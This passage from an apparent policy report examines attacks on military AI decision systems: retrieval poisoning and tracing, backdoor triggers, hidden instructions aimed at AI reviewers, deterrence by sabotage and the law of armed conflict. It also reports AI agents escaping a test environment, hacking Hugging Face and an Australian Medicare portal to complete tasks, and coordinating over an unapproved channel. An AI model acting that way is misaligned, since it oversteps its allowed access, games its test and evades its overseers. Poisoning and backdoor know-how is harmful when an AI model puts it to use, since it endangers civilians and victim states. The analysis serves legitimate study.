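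*Needle-in-RAG* (Cui and Liu, 2026) traces a wrong answer to planted text without examining the model's internals. The software hides one retrieved passage and asks the question again. If the wrong answer disappears, it hides single sentences within that passage, then phrases, until it reaches the few words responsible. In tests with six language models and two collections containing more than 11 million texts, it balanced finding the planted words against wrongly flagging others better than the other methods tested. It requires control of the document store and a full log of each question, the answer and the passages used. It also assumes that nobody has tampered with the model or the computers it runs on, which an army under attack may not be able to rely on.

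Both methods trace an answer that somebody already suspects back to the passage that caused it, but they don't determine whether that passage is a lie. Suppose the software tells a commander that a bridge is intact when it has collapsed, and the trace leads to one report. The report may have come from an enemy agent, or from a tired scout who looked at the wrong bridge. AttnTrace will return its five passages in either case. Hidden instructions are much easier to judge, because nobody hides them by accident. Wang and colleagues cite a newspaper investigation which found that researchers from 14 universities had hidden instructions in their papers, some in white or tiny text, telling AI reviewers to be positive.

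Tracing is much harder when the poisoned examples were in the training data, because the model keeps only the parameters they helped to shape. Hershkovitz calls such forensic attribution "immature and costly". Even a successful trace identifies only a document. To learn who planted it, investigators have to use older methods, such as questioning the contractor's staff or finding out who paid for a website.

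### False warships in the Black Sea

In the summer of 2021, somebody supplied false positions for NATO warships, and outsiders worked out almost everything about the deception except who was behind it. Ships broadcast their identity and position by radio through the automatic identification system, and public websites map these signals. On the night of 18 June, these sites showed the British destroyer HMS Defender and the Dutch frigate Evertsen leaving Odesa and sailing to within about two nautical miles of Sevastopol, the base of Russia's Black Sea Fleet. But webcams in Odesa showed both ships at the quay all night, the naval analyst H I Sutton reported for USNI News.

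Bjorn Bergman, an analyst working with the environmental groups SkyTruth and Global Fishing Watch, then searched for similar cases and checked suspect tracks against satellite images. He found false positions for about a hundred warships from more than a dozen countries, going back to August 2020. The false tracks were deliberate, because a faulty transmitter might put one ship in the wrong place but would not produce a smooth, plausible course to an opponent's naval base, and a hundred transmitters would not develop the same fault.

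Nobody has proved who made the false tracks. Todd Humphreys, a specialist in satellite navigation at the University of Texas, told Wired that the pattern resembled Russian disinformation but that he could not be sure. Russia had a possible motive, since the tracks made NATO look provocative. But hardly anyone could be ruled out for lack of capability, because the equipment and skill required are modest and it was not clear whether the culprit had broadcast radio signals or fed false data straight to the websites.

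The false tracks did no known harm, and a webcam was enough to expose them. Days later, Defender did sail through waters off Crimea that Russia claims. Russia said it had fired warning shots and dropped bombs in the ship's path, which Britain denied. Software that merges shipping data with other sources, as several military platforms do, could have presented the false voyage as a precedent for the actual one.

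### Intruders nobody sent

In July 2026 agents belonging to the American company OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. Hugging Face found the intrusion quickly. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how the intruder entered through a malicious dataset, stole credentials and moved between internal systems over a weekend. The company used its own AI to analyse a log of more than 17,000 events in hours, a job that would usually take days. It knew how the intruder had worked, but not which model was behind it or who was running it.

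OpenAI did not know at first that it was the source of the intrusion either. When Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July, OpenAI got in touch to ask whether it was among those affected, according to Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*. Four days later, OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen credentials it had found in its own investigation. OpenAI realised that it was the source only when Hugging Face replied that it had already cancelled them because the intruder had used them.

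OpenAI (2026) explained that it had been testing its models' hacking skills when the models broke out of the test environment and into Hugging Face to get the answers to the test. METR, which evaluates AI systems, found in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that the agents had coordinated the attack over several days on a message board that nobody had approved. Alspach (2026) reported in *5 Things To Know On OpenAI Hugging Face Autonomous Hack* that Hugging Face's chief executive saw "no malicious intent" by OpenAI. Even with OpenAI cooperating, some details took longer to settle. According to *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, Hugging Face had to correct its account of outside parties' roles on 30 July, and the operator of one outside system involved in the attack was still unknown.

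Such an intrusion was deliberate in that the agents searched for weaknesses and exploited them, so it was not a malfunction in the ordinary sense. But no person told them to do it.

An Australian government agency had a similar experience but learned of it much later. An OpenAI agent, asked to research medical spending, broke into a Medicare statistics portal on 19 June. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, after reviewing billions of agent runs, and emailed the agency on 10 September, 83 days after the breach. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), drawing on documents tabled in parliament, reports that the email went unread for more than a day and that the prime minister's office heard about the breach nine days after the email arrived. Euronews' *Rogue AI agents tried and failed to hack US and Canadian government* (2026) describes unsuccessful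 attempts elsewhere.

None of these targets was a military decision system. But suppose that during a crisis over Taiwan, China found an American company's AI agents in the network that feeds its targeting software. Chinese investigators might correctly trace them to servers in the United States but wrongly conclude that Washington had sent them. If Beijing asked, American officials could honestly deny it, and might not yet know that an American company was responsible. The denial would be hard to believe, because a government that had ordered the intrusion could now blame a runaway agent. Advocates of data poisoning already cite deniability as an advantage, and agents that act without orders make attacks easier to deny.

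Automation can also make an intruder easier to detect. Otto (2026), in *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*, reports that the tools used in the attack were fast at the expense of stealth and left conspicuous traces. Google attributed the attack to Russian speakers, but their language is weak evidence of whom they work for.

### What intelligence adds

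Governments seldom identify an attacker from evidence on the victim's computers alone. Thomas Rid and Ben Buchanan argued in *Attributing Cyber Attacks* (2015) that investigators combine technical traces with what they know about an opponent's organisations, habits and aims. In a study the same year, the political scientist Jon Lindsay added that attackers find it hardest to stay anonymous when the stakes are high, because the victim then investigates with all its resources. The stakes would certainly be high in an attack on warning or command software.

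The attack on the 2018 Winter Olympics in South Korea supports their view. Malware disrupted the opening ceremony's networks, and its code contained features that pointed to North Korea. Within about two weeks the Washington Post reported that American intelligence agencies blamed Russian military hackers, who had tried to make the attack look North Korean. In 2020 the United States charged six Russian officers over this and other attacks. The forensic evidence had misled some outside analysts, and the intelligence agencies corrected the mistake.

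A spy in the attacker's headquarters, or a tap on its communications, could solve a poisoning case in the same way, even if the poisoned data had entered through a public website and left no trail in the victim's network. But the victim must have such a source in place beforehand, and may not want to reveal it by explaining how it knows. Two weeks, though quick for an investigation, is also slow in a crisis when warning software may be failing.

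Context is less independent evidence than it appears. When a victim estimates how many flagged faults are attacks, context determines how many attacks it expects. A government that falls back on context in a crisis is therefore relying partly on its own fears, as in 1998, when context pointed to Iraq.

An attacker sometimes reveals its identity by using the attack. If ninety tanks cross the border with marks on their turrets that trigger a backdoor, the defending army will know who planted it. If engineers find the backdoor a month earlier, the best clue is that the poisoned training pictures show the neighbour's tanks. But a third state that wanted the two countries to fight could have chosen the same pictures.

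## Can such attacks deter an opponent or send a message?

A victim that has identified its attacker still has to work out what the attacker wanted. Most of the attacks described so far work best unnoticed, but a state might also want a rival to know that the rival's software could fail, in the hope that the rival will abandon an invasion or back down in a crisis. This is deterrence, which means persuading an opponent not to act by convincing it that acting would bring it too much harm or would probably fail.

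### Proof gives the access away

A threat works only if the opponent believes it. The best proof that a state can corrupt a rival's software is a demonstration, but that helps the rival find and fix the weakness. *Invisible Doomsday Machines* (Green and Long, 2017) describes this dilemma for "clandestine capabilities", which, unlike a tank, may stop working once an opponent learns of them. In the 1960s, the US Navy was good at tracking Soviet missile submarines but kept this secret, fearing that Moscow would make them quieter. After a spy ring revealed the secret, the United States needed years to recover even part of the ability. A state can claim such a capability without proving it, but the opponent will probably treat the claim as a bluff.

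In *Conceal or Reveal?* (2020), Green and Long argue that states have more reason to reveal such secrets than is commonly thought. They argue that in long peacetime rivalries, a state is more likely to reveal a capability that it could replace and that the opponent may struggle to counter. In 1983, for example, the Reagan administration released intercepted Soviet air defence conversations to show that Moscow was lying about how it had shot down a Korean airliner. The Americans had other ways to listen, and the Soviet air defence force was likely to resist an expensive change to its radio procedures.

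A backdoor in a targeting model fails both tests. Planting it may have taken years and one well-placed contractor, and the victim can replace the model. Washington apparently judged Canopy Wing, its plan to disrupt Soviet command, in the same way and never signalled it to Moscow. Other techniques survive disclosure much better:

| Technique | What the opponent can do once it knows | Does the threat survive? |
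|---|---|---|
| Strikes on data centres, power or cables | Disperse and harden them, which takes years | Yes |
| Jamming | Change frequencies, add power, use other links | Mostly |
| Decoys | Add sensors and human checks, but never rule out fakes | Yes, and suspicion of decoys may itself slow the opponent |
| Adversarial inputs | Retrain the model on the known pattern | The pattern no; the ability to design another, perhaps |
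| Planted documents | Delete them and filter the source | Partly, while the opponent still reads public material |
| Backdoors | Retrain or replace the model | No, unless the replacement has the same flaw |
| Stolen access to a network | Change credentials and close the entry point | No |

Most of the threats that survive predate AI, since commanders could already threaten an opponent's headquarters with missiles, jammers and dummy tanks.

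A state can sometimes reveal a capability while hiding how it works. According to Green and Long, the United States let the Soviets learn in the 1980s that stealth aircraft were real while feeding them misleading technical details. In 1988 the CIA still had no evidence of a Soviet system to counter the aircraft. A state could try something similar by making a fictitious convoy appear on a rival's screens at an announced hour. But an army can restore an older AI model or switch to another supplier without finding out how the attack worked, whereas the Soviet Union could not quickly replace its radars.

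Secrecy also makes the threat harder to manage. Holmes (2020) points out in *Article Review 145* that a weapon may perform worse than expected in battle if its users have never practised with it under realistic conditions. An American wargamer told Green and Long that the most secret capabilities appear in classified games as "magic pixie dust", which players must trust. Few officials know about these programmes, so a diplomat could promise restraint without knowing that another agency has just tampered with the other side's software.

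### Discouragement without a threat

An attacker can also discourage an opponent without threatening it. *Clandestine Distortion and Sanctions* (Vićić, Davis and Mehta, 2025) analyses hidden attacks that make a government doubt its own abilities. Its main example is Stuxnet, the malware that the United States and Israel allegedly used against Iran's uranium centrifuges. Perhaps more than 20 percent of the centrifuges failed, when engineers might have expected up to 10 percent. The instruments showed nothing wrong, and Iran fired some of its scientists.

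Suppose a government values a project at 100 and would lose 30 to sanctions by continuing it. If its engineers give the project a 50 percent chance of success, the project is worth 50 and the government carries on. Hidden sabotage then makes tests fail and the estimate drops to 20 percent, so the project is worth only 20, less than the loss from sanctions. But if the government thinks sabotage and real flaws are equally likely to explain the failures, its estimate rises to 35 percent and it carries on.

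In the extreme case, the rival always expects sabotage and adjusts for it, so the attacker gains nothing. The attacker must still fund the operation, because stopping would make the rival even more confident.

Iran became more willing to negotiate while it did not know about Stuxnet, and it signed a nuclear agreement in 2015. After the malware became public, Iranian officials suspected sabotage when a fire and then a blackout hit the site Stuxnet had targeted, and the foreign minister promised more enrichment. Vićić and colleagues concede that nobody can know whether the talks would have happened anyway. Sanctions were also tightening in those years, so the case is suggestive at best.

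Corrupted planning software could discourage an invasion in the same way, by making its forecasts more pessimistic. Chang proposes something similar, in which Taiwan's navy would pollute the data behind China's AI wargames. This tactic would work only while Beijing trusted the forecasts. Taiwan couldn't see the results, so it might not know whether its false data had made an invasion look harder or easier.

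### A withdrawal that looks like an advance

In a crisis, governments also need to show restraint, and a corrupted decision system can make a peaceful gesture look alarming. Suppose that in the invented border case, the neighbour's ninety tanks are in the northern sector, carrying the marks that trigger the backdoor and hide them from the army's model. To calm things down, the neighbour's leaders pull the brigade back to a rear sector that the army's satellites also cover. Before leaving, the crews paint over the marks, because every extra photograph of the trigger makes it easier to discover. The model can then detect the tanks, so the withdrawal may look like a buildup.

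On the next satellite pass, the tank count in the northern sector is still zero, but in the rear sector it has jumped from zero to ninety, and the decision-support system alerts the commander to a new armoured brigade. When the neighbour announces that it has withdrawn a brigade from the north, the army finds no record of one there, so the announcement looks like a lie to cover a build-up.

Suppose the army had put the chance of an attack at 40 percent, and that a peaceful rival would pull back like this five times in ten but a rival about to attack only once in ten. If the army had seen the withdrawal correctly, its estimate would have fallen to about 12 percent. Instead, it sees a new brigade near the border, which it would expect eight times in ten before an attack and twice in ten otherwise. Its estimate rises to

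$$\frac{0.4 \times 0.8}{0.4 \times 0.8 + 0.6 \times 0.2} \approx 73 \text{ percent.}$$

In the earlier calculation of when to strike first, a government that expected to fare badly if attacked would strike if it put the chance of an attack above 50 percent. The neighbour could correct the mistake by explaining the marks, but it would have to admit during a crisis that it had tampered with the army's software.

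The case is contrived, since an analyst who compared the photographs could see that the vehicles had moved. The two leaders could also bypass the software by telephone, though the army's staff would check whatever the neighbour said against what the software showed them. The same problem affects warnings and offers to stop, because a state that has corrupted a rival's intelligence summaries can't be sure that its own messages will reach the rival's leaders as intended.

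Even AI that nobody has tampered with can also make threats less effective. In *AI Arms and Influence*, language models played the leaders in simulated nuclear crises, and opponents de-escalated after only 25 percent of 268 nuclear-level actions. The few successful threats came from players that had already shown they would follow through. These results are poor evidence of how human leaders would behave, but staff who ask a similar model how to respond to a warning might get advice to escalate.

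### Pressure by degrees

Under Schelling's conditions for coercion, as Vićić and colleagues summarise them, the victim must know that it is suffering because of something it is doing, and that the suffering will end if it stops. Because some attacks are reversible, a state might hope to increase pressure gradually and remove it once the opponent gives way, but it would still have to make clear to the opponent why the pressure began.

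Jamming comes closest to meeting both conditions. If the neighbour jams a border radar for an hour each time the army's patrols cross a disputed line, the army can see the loss, locate the transmitter and watch the radar recover. Ransomware also makes the terms clear, because the attacker locks the victim's files and demands payment for the key. A state could lock a rival's target database and offer the key in return for a halt to an offensive. The rival would then have to decide whether to trust a database that its enemy had accessed.

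Deception is much harder to use to deter an opponent or send a message. The opponent may not notice spoofed signals while they last, and if it does, it can't easily tell afterwards whether the spoofing has stopped or just become harder to detect. Poisoning is even harder to use for these purposes, because the attacker can't call it off or easily prove that it planted nothing else.

A state that prefers to stay anonymous could send a message by repeating its attacks. Vićić and colleagues describe a model by Michael Joseph in which a government learns what to avoid because it is consistently attacked after the same behaviour. An army whose software has a hundred ordinary faults a year might miss the pattern, and each attack would give its engineers another chance to find out how the attacker gets in.

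An attacker could therefore plausibly apply graduated pressure by visibly interfering with systems that the victim can do without for a while. Hidden corruption is poorly suited to this purpose, and even a brief outage in a warning system is dangerous because the victim might take it for a rehearsal of a longer one.

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

The best-known proposal for deterrence by sabotage concerns the development of AI, not the software armies already use. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that states will not let a rival gain sole control of superintelligence, which they define as AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. The rival might use it to dominate everyone else or might lose control of it, so other states would sabotage any such project before it succeeded. The expectation of sabotage would discourage anyone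 from trying. They call this regime Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction of the nuclear age. The sabotage would escalate from covert interference with a project to open cyber attacks, physical strikes and, eventually, attacks on targets unrelated to AI.

Critics doubt that states could tell when to act. *Refining MAIM* (2025), an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), examines the red line that Hendrycks has suggested, thousands of AI systems doing AI research without human help. Progress towards that point is gradual, and a foreign government would struggle to monitor it. Under the proposal, the threat of sabotage would give states leverage to demand inspections. MIRI calls this circular, because without inspections a state can't tell when to carry out the threat.

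MIRI also argues that sabotage would delay a project but not stop it. Developers track a model's performance closely during training and can go back to a saved version if someone interferes. Even Stuxnet probably damaged only about 11 percent of the centrifuges it could have reached. If delay isn't enough to deter a government that expects to dominate the world, the saboteur has to threaten wider attacks, which are much more likely to start a war.

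RAND analyst Mazarr argues in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that MAIM would not be a source of stability. Mutual assured destruction depended on neither side being able to win by striking first, whereas MAIM makes striking first the policy. Mazarr doubts that either the United States or China could hit hundreds of AI sites on the other's territory without nuclear weapons. Because there is no obvious threshold for a strike, he and his colleagues expect "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror."

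Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that the race to superintelligence creates these dangers, with or without MAIM. They argue that vague red lines can still deter, and that early, limited sabotage can show a rival where the line is. Sabotage can deter even if the saboteur can't be identified, because any government that expects sabotage has a reason to hold back. A rival that keeps racing must still spend time and money protecting its data centres.

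In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney tests the argument in three steps, with the United States as the leader and China as the saboteur. Delaney gives a 70 percent chance that China would expect an American superintelligence to disempower it, a 60 percent chance that it would then carry out sabotage serious enough to delay American development by at least six months, and a 60 percent chance that the United States would then back down. The chance of all three is about 25 percent. These are one analyst's judgements, but they show how an outcome that depends on several fairly likely steps can itself be unlikely.

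Some objections to MAIM are weaker when the target is a decision system already in service. An invasion is a clearer red line than a gradual advance in AI research. MIRI's point about delay is also weaker in a war, because freezing an army's target list for six hours could ruin its opening offensive, while the same delay would hardly matter to a laboratory.

But MAIM also relies on features that decision systems lack. Training the most capable models takes enormous data centres that are hard to hide, so a state can threaten them openly without losing the ability to attack them. A finished targeting model is a file that can run in many places, and most ways of corrupting it stop working once they are disclosed. A state can still see an attack coming after sabotage of a laboratory in peacetime, but it may not after sabotage of its warning or command software in a crisis.

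Delaney suggests that China might claim to have planted backdoors in American models, whether or not it had, to make the United States reluctant to use them for sensitive work. A state could use the same tactic against a rival's military system without revealing any real access it had. The claim could also force the rival into a costly search, and existing scanners can't reliably show that a model is clean. The rival might dismiss the claim, or use it to justify an audit it should have done anyway. In a crisis, it might believe the claim and conclude that an attack is imminent.

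### Deterring attacks by staying opaque

A state can also try to deter attacks on its own software. Kunertova advises NATO to "deter by ambiguity" by hiding how its sensitive AI works. An attacker who can't predict how a model will respond can't build a war plan around deceiving it. RAND's laboratory tests found that secrecy alone gave a model little protection, but it could still deter an attacker, who needs confidence in the result as well as a good chance of success before starting a war.

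Opacity is risky if it hides what a system is for as well as how it works. A rival that can't tell a supply planner from a nuclear warning system can't deliberately avoid attacking the warning system. In one of Kunertova's own future scenarios, exaggerated claims about AI lead nuclear powers to interpret routine exercises as cover for a surprise attack. Keeping capabilities vague could encourage that fear, so NATO would do better to hide a model's design and weaknesses than its purpose.

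Hendrycks and Khoja defend a different kind of ambiguity, about how a state would respond to an attack. American generals have hinted at nuclear retaliation for a sufficiently destructive cyber attack on critical infrastructure, and nobody has taken down the American power grid. This is weak evidence that the ambiguity deters attacks, because rivals may have had other reasons not to try. It is even less clear how states would respond to attacks on military AI. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) finds states' red lines on AI unclear and expects them to depend on how integral the AI is to a state's military power.

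An armed force can advertise its resilience more easily than a secret weapon, because an opponent can't defeat a rehearsed backup just by patching its own software. Mazarr recommends dispersing and hardening American AI infrastructure and preparing to operate without it. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy*, also favour resilience as a way to deter conflict over AI. An armed force could demonstrate its resilience by inviting foreign observers to an exercise in which a headquarters works with its AI switched off. Opponents would see less to gain from corrupting the software if the staff coped, but the observers would learn what to attack if the staff did badly.

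## What does international law already restrict?

No treaty mentions attacks on an opponent's AI, so lawyers have to apply older rules. Once an armed conflict begins, international humanitarian law (also called the law of armed conflict) governs how each side fights. In peacetime, states rely on vaguer rules against using force and interfering in one another's affairs. A single operation may fall under both sets of rules, because an armed force can poison a model in peacetime and benefit from it in war.

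### Ruses and perfidy

The law of armed conflict allows most deception. Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, permits ruses such as camouflage, decoys and false information. In *Is wearing these sunglasses an attack?* (*International Review of the Red Cross*, 2024), Kwik considers most measures against AI to be such ruses. The title refers to soldiers who wear sunglasses to fool an opponent's model that has been poisoned to classify anyone wearing them as a civilian.

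Perfidy means leading enemies to believe that the law obliges them to protect you, or entitles them to protection, and then betraying that trust, for example by pretending to surrender and then shooting. The Protocol forbids killing, injuring or capturing an enemy this way. The United States and Israel have not joined it, but the Hague rules of 1907 already forbade killing or wounding by treachery. *Can AI Teach Itself to Abuse IHL-Protected Indicators?* (2025), published on the Lieber Institute's blog, Articles of War, explains why deception has this limit. Belligerents learned that unlimited deception leaves everyone worse off, because soldiers would start shooting at ambulances if any ambulance might carry gunmen. They therefore gave certain signs, including the Red Cross emblem, special protection.

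Lawyers disagree about whether anyone can commit perfidy against a machine. *Perfidious Warfare and AI Systems* (Velenczei, 2025) points out that the rule against perfidy depends on belief, confidence and trust. *AI-on-AI Perfidy and the Law of Armed Conflict* (White, Kwik and Velenczei, 2026) argues that every element of the rule becomes uncertain once machines are involved. In a separate article, Kwik prefers the view that only a human can be deceived in the legal sense, but sees a stronger case for perfidy when a false label makes a human operator cancel a strike. In decision support, a human always makes the decision, so the rule should apply more readily to corrupting a target list than to deceiving an autonomous weapon.

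In the invented border case, the neighbour's backdoor made the model report tanks as trucks, which is close to ordinary camouflage because many trucks are military. Suppose the mark had made the model report ambulances instead, and an officer had held fire for that reason. If the tank crews had used the opening to kill, the neighbour would have committed perfidy. Perfidy would be harder to prove if the neighbour had only wanted the model to report anything except "tank" and it had reported "ambulance" by chance.

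An attacker could also make an opponent's software detect dozens of imaginary civilians around an arms depot, so that a strike would appear to cause too much civilian harm. Kwik's first instinct is that this is not human shielding, because no real civilian is in danger, but he thinks lawyers could reasonably argue either way.

### When does interference count as an attack?

Whether an operation counts as an attack matters because whoever launches an attack must check the target, take feasible precautions and call it off if the expected civilian harm is excessive. The Protocol defines attacks as acts of violence. A painted pattern is not violent in itself, so lawyers increasingly look at its effects. The Tallinn Manual 2.0, an international group of experts' account of how existing law applies to cyber operations, classifies a cyber operation as an attack if it is reasonably expected to injure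 people or damage objects.

Loss of function is harder to classify. Major Emily Bobenrieth, an army lawyer, explains in Articles of War's *Gaps and Seams in the Law of Armed Conflict* (2025) that most of the Tallinn experts would count loss of function as damage only if repair required new physical parts. The Pentagon's manual on the law of war compares an operation's effects with those of a physical use of force. By either standard, freezing a target list for an afternoon is probably not an attack, while adding a false entry that causes a house to be bombed might be.

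Kwik sorts operations by what their author wants and can foresee:

| What the author wants the enemy's system to do | Is it an attack, in Kwik's view? |
|---|---|
| Strike the enemy's own forces | Yes |
| Strike civilians | Yes, and an unlawful one |
| Waste its fire on anything except real targets | Yes, if the author can reasonably foresee harm |
| Overlook real targets | Generally no, though a serious loss of military capacity might change the answer |
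| Make errors of any kind | Yes, if the author can reasonably foresee harm |

His test is a proposal, and no court has applied it to a deceived AI system.

### A bus that looks like a launcher

Suppose the two states in the border case are at war. To protect its mobile missile launchers, the neighbour finds a roof pattern that makes the army's model classify a bus as a launcher. It can lawfully paint the pattern on empty buses in a remote field as decoys. But if it paints 200 city buses in service, the army's software may add them to a target list, and officers may approve strikes on them.

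If the neighbour wants passengers to die so that the world condemns the army, the neighbour is attacking civilians, and those responsible may be guilty of war crimes. The Oslo Manual, a 2020 guide by another group of experts, supports this conclusion. It holds that a person who takes control of an enemy weapon becomes responsible for its use, to the extent of that control, and it applies the same principle to someone who interferes with a weapon to make it strike civilians.

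Lawyers disagree more when the neighbour only wants the army to waste missiles and does not care what they hit. Under the Oslo Manual, the neighbour may breach its general duty to take care of civilians if it foresees indiscriminate strikes without intending them, but the army keeps the duties of an attacker. The lawyer William Boothby uses "parry" to mean turning a weapon away from its target without choosing a new one, and he also leaves the attacker's duties with whoever fired. Kwik places those duties on the neighbour if it could foresee the harm, because the army often has no way to detect the pattern.

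If, for example, the model mistakes 30 percent of the 200 marked buses for launchers, it will flag 60. If officers catch nine in ten of those errors, the army will strike six buses, and with 20 passengers on each, 120 people will be in danger. The neighbour can predict roughly how many buses the army will hit, though not which ones. Kwik's test would require the neighbour to weigh those lives against the launchers it expects to save, and it would almost certainly have to abandon the plan. The Oslo Manual would not require that calculation, but the neighbour would still probably break the law by exposing civilians so recklessly.

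Corn, a former legal adviser to US Cyber Command, is more sceptical about shifting responsibility. In *Law of Armed Conflict Implications of AI-Induced Fog of War* (2026), he doubts that corrupting an enemy's decisions amounts to controlling them, and warns that treating it as control could relieve the deceived side of its own duties. He points out that the problem is older than AI. On D-Day the Allies dropped dummy parachutists over inhabited parts of Normandy to draw German troops away from the beaches. Kwik gives a closer parallel from the same war, in which false British intelligence reports led Germany to bomb civilian neighbourhoods.

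Kwik's framework partly answers Corn's objection, because it still requires the army to monitor its systems and protect civilians even if the neighbour counts as the attacker. A person would still recognise a bus with a strange roof, so an officer who approves the strike without opening the image has probably failed to verify the target. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) argues that an armed force cannot excuse such a failure by citing time pressure it deliberately created. The army would have a stronger defence if the officer had only a blurred radar image and no time to get a better one, because Kwik would hold it responsible only for tampering it could foresee and identify.

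An army could reduce this danger by checking the software before using it. American policy requires a legal review of new weapons, but according to Bobenrieth, the Pentagon's manual does not treat every cyber capability as a weapon. Software that only recommends targets might therefore escape the full review. She also reports that a panel of experts agreed commanders must watch for unintended behavior in AI systems, including behavior caused by poisoned data.

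Proving the neighbour's intent would be difficult, but Kwik suggests inferring it from the technique. A backdoor gives whoever plants it so much control over the error and its timing that they almost certainly wanted the result. A pattern painted on a roof is weaker evidence, and the neighbour can paint over it after the strike.

### Poisoning before a war

Kwik thinks poisoning is less likely than a backdoor to count as an attack, because the attacker may not know when, where or whether the enemy will use the poisoned model. An attacker who triggers a backdoor during a war, however, chooses the moment and can often predict the result. The law therefore places the fewest restrictions on attackers who act early and take no further action.

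The law of armed conflict does not apply retroactively to acts committed before a conflict, even if they cause harm during it. Legal scholar Samuel White examines this gap in *Poisoned Wells Before The War* (Articles of War, 2026). He wants to explore whether the Martens Clause could help, since it leaves people under the protection of "the principles of humanity" in cases that treaties do not cover. He concedes that most lawyers confine the clause to armed conflict, and that it would provide a reason for restraint but no detailed rules.

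The peacetime rules leave much of this gap open. *Attacking Big Data*, an Articles of War summary of a 2024 book chapter by Gary Corn and Eric Jensen, considers whether the United States could lawfully corrupt the data China uses to develop AI. It concludes that poisoning the data would probably not amount to a use of force, which the UN Charter generally forbids, and that no rule bans cyber sabotage as such. International law does forbid a state to coerce another on matters the other is entitled to decide for itself, so the legality of poisoning would depend on its intended result. Secretly making a model less accurate may not be coercion. Locking a rival's target database and demanding a change of policy looks much more like it, so an attack that works as a signal may be easier to condemn than one that stays hidden.

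States also disagree about whether hacking violates sovereignty. Kurosaki (2026), in *The AI Sovereignty Paradox*, divides their positions into three groups:

- France and the African Union hold that any unauthorised access by a state to another's computer systems is a violation.
- Most Western and like-minded states require a harmful effect, such as physical damage, lost functionality or interference with government functions.
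- Britain does not accept that sovereignty is yet a separate rule in cyberspace, and the United States has avoided committing itself.

A dormant backdoor causes no visible damage, so its victim may have no claim under the second position until the model fails. Kurosaki explains that a state can take countermeasures, which are steps that would otherwise break the law, only in response to an unlawful act. Without one, it is limited to lawful but unfriendly measures, such as expelling diplomats, or a narrow plea of necessity.

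Kurosaki thinks the law is moving towards the French and African position, partly because governments that value their freedom to hack now want protection for their own AI. That would be a big change for the United States, which has the most to lose by restricting its own operations. Even the strictest position may cover only part of the problem, because some poisoning requires no unauthorised access. Kurosaki cites researchers who bought expired web addresses that the datasets behind major AI models still pointed to. They showed that an attacker could have poisoned parts of those datasets this way for as little as $60.

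### Covert action under American law

Writing for the Lieber Institute, Major Conti bases the case for poisoning Chinese and Russian models on the US covert action statute. The statute covers secret activities meant to influence political, economic or military conditions abroad, and requires a written finding by the president and notice to Congress. Conti argues that poisoning fits this definition. An intelligence agency could lead the operation with technical help from the Pentagon, as in the 2011 raid that killed Osama bin Laden.

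Conti would also apply the law-of-war principles of distinction, proportionality and necessity, although he acknowledges that they are not binding outside armed conflict. He bases his proposals to spare civilian systems and restrict the triggers on these principles. Such limits would be American policy, which a later president could drop.

As Conti argues, a president could probably authorise the operation under American law, but it might still violate international law. The statute bars a finding that would violate the Constitution or another American statute, but does not mention international law. Oversight may also be weaker than Conti suggests, because in 2018 Congress classified secret military cyber operations as traditional military activities, which the covert-action rules exclude. If the Pentagon hacked a rival's training data itself, it might not need a presidential finding.

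White questions whether an attacker could keep the damage within Conti's limits. Contaminating an armoured vehicle's fuel does limited harm to civilians, but corrupted data can spread to systems the attacker never meant to touch, because armed forces, companies and public services reuse and share datasets. Engineers may also be unable to remove its effects from a trained model. An attacker can restrict a trigger more easily than it can restrict who uses a file. Conti's limits are therefore most plausible for a dataset that only one armed force uses, and least plausible for material planted in public.

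### When the data belongs to everyone

Bresnick and Probasco warn that corrupting data for military ends could also harm its civilian users. Armed forces already use data that companies collect for other purposes. According to *Iran War Shows Adversaries Can Exploit Big Data, Too* (Sherman, 2026), US Central Command received reports of an adversary using commercial location data to track and target American troops in the Middle East. The data probably came from mobile phones through advertising systems or data sellers. American forces might flood that market with false locations to protect themselves, but doing so would also mislead traffic planners, researchers and anyone else who bought the data.

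Planted text can mislead the public in the same way. *The next election influence campaign will target your AI chatbot* (Johnson, 2026) describes a network of fake local news sites covering 14 American states that researchers believe was built to influence AI chatbots' answers about election races. The campaign is political, but an armed force that planted false reports for an enemy's language model would also put them on the public web, where ordinary readers and their chatbots would find them.

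The law protects civilian objects from attack, but lawyers disagree about whether data is an object. Most of the Tallinn experts thought it was not, because it is intangible, and Israel has taken a similar position. France treats civilian content data as protected, and the International Committee of the Red Cross has warned that excluding essential civilian data would leave a serious gap. If the Tallinn majority is right, an armed force could corrupt a city's land records during a war without attacking a civilian object, provided nobody foresaw physical harm. Corrupting hospital records so that doctors give patients the wrong drugs would still count as an attack under the effects test.

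The legal status of data centres is clearer than that of the data they hold. A data centre is an object, so an enemy may lawfully strike it only if it contributes effectively to military action and its destruction offers a definite military advantage. ICT4Peace's *Bombing Clouds* (2026), written after the strikes on Amazon's data centres in the Gulf, warns that attacks on commercial clouds may become easier to justify as armed forces run more AI on them. The attacker would still have to weigh the expected civilian deaths and damage to civilian property against the military advantage, including any harm caused by the loss of hospital systems. Lawyers are less sure whether lost bank records also count, because that depends on whether data is an object.

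## Could states agree not to attack each other's decision systems?

Existing law forbids few attacks on an opponent's decision systems, especially before a war, so restraint would have to come from a new understanding between rivals. That understanding could be a norm, meaning a shared expectation about how states behave, rather than a treaty. A norm can hold as long as each side thinks it is better off keeping to it.

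### What a norm of restraint needs

For an agreement to work, both sides must have an interest in restraint. *AI and International Stability*, a 2021 study by the Center for a New American Security, traces this idea to the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. Washington and Moscow accepted that war might come, but neither wanted one to begin through an accident or a misunderstanding, so they set up a hotline in 1963. The two sides must also agree on what is off limits. The victim must have some chance of detecting a breach, and the offender must face a consequence, such as retaliation in kind or the loss of the other side's restraint.

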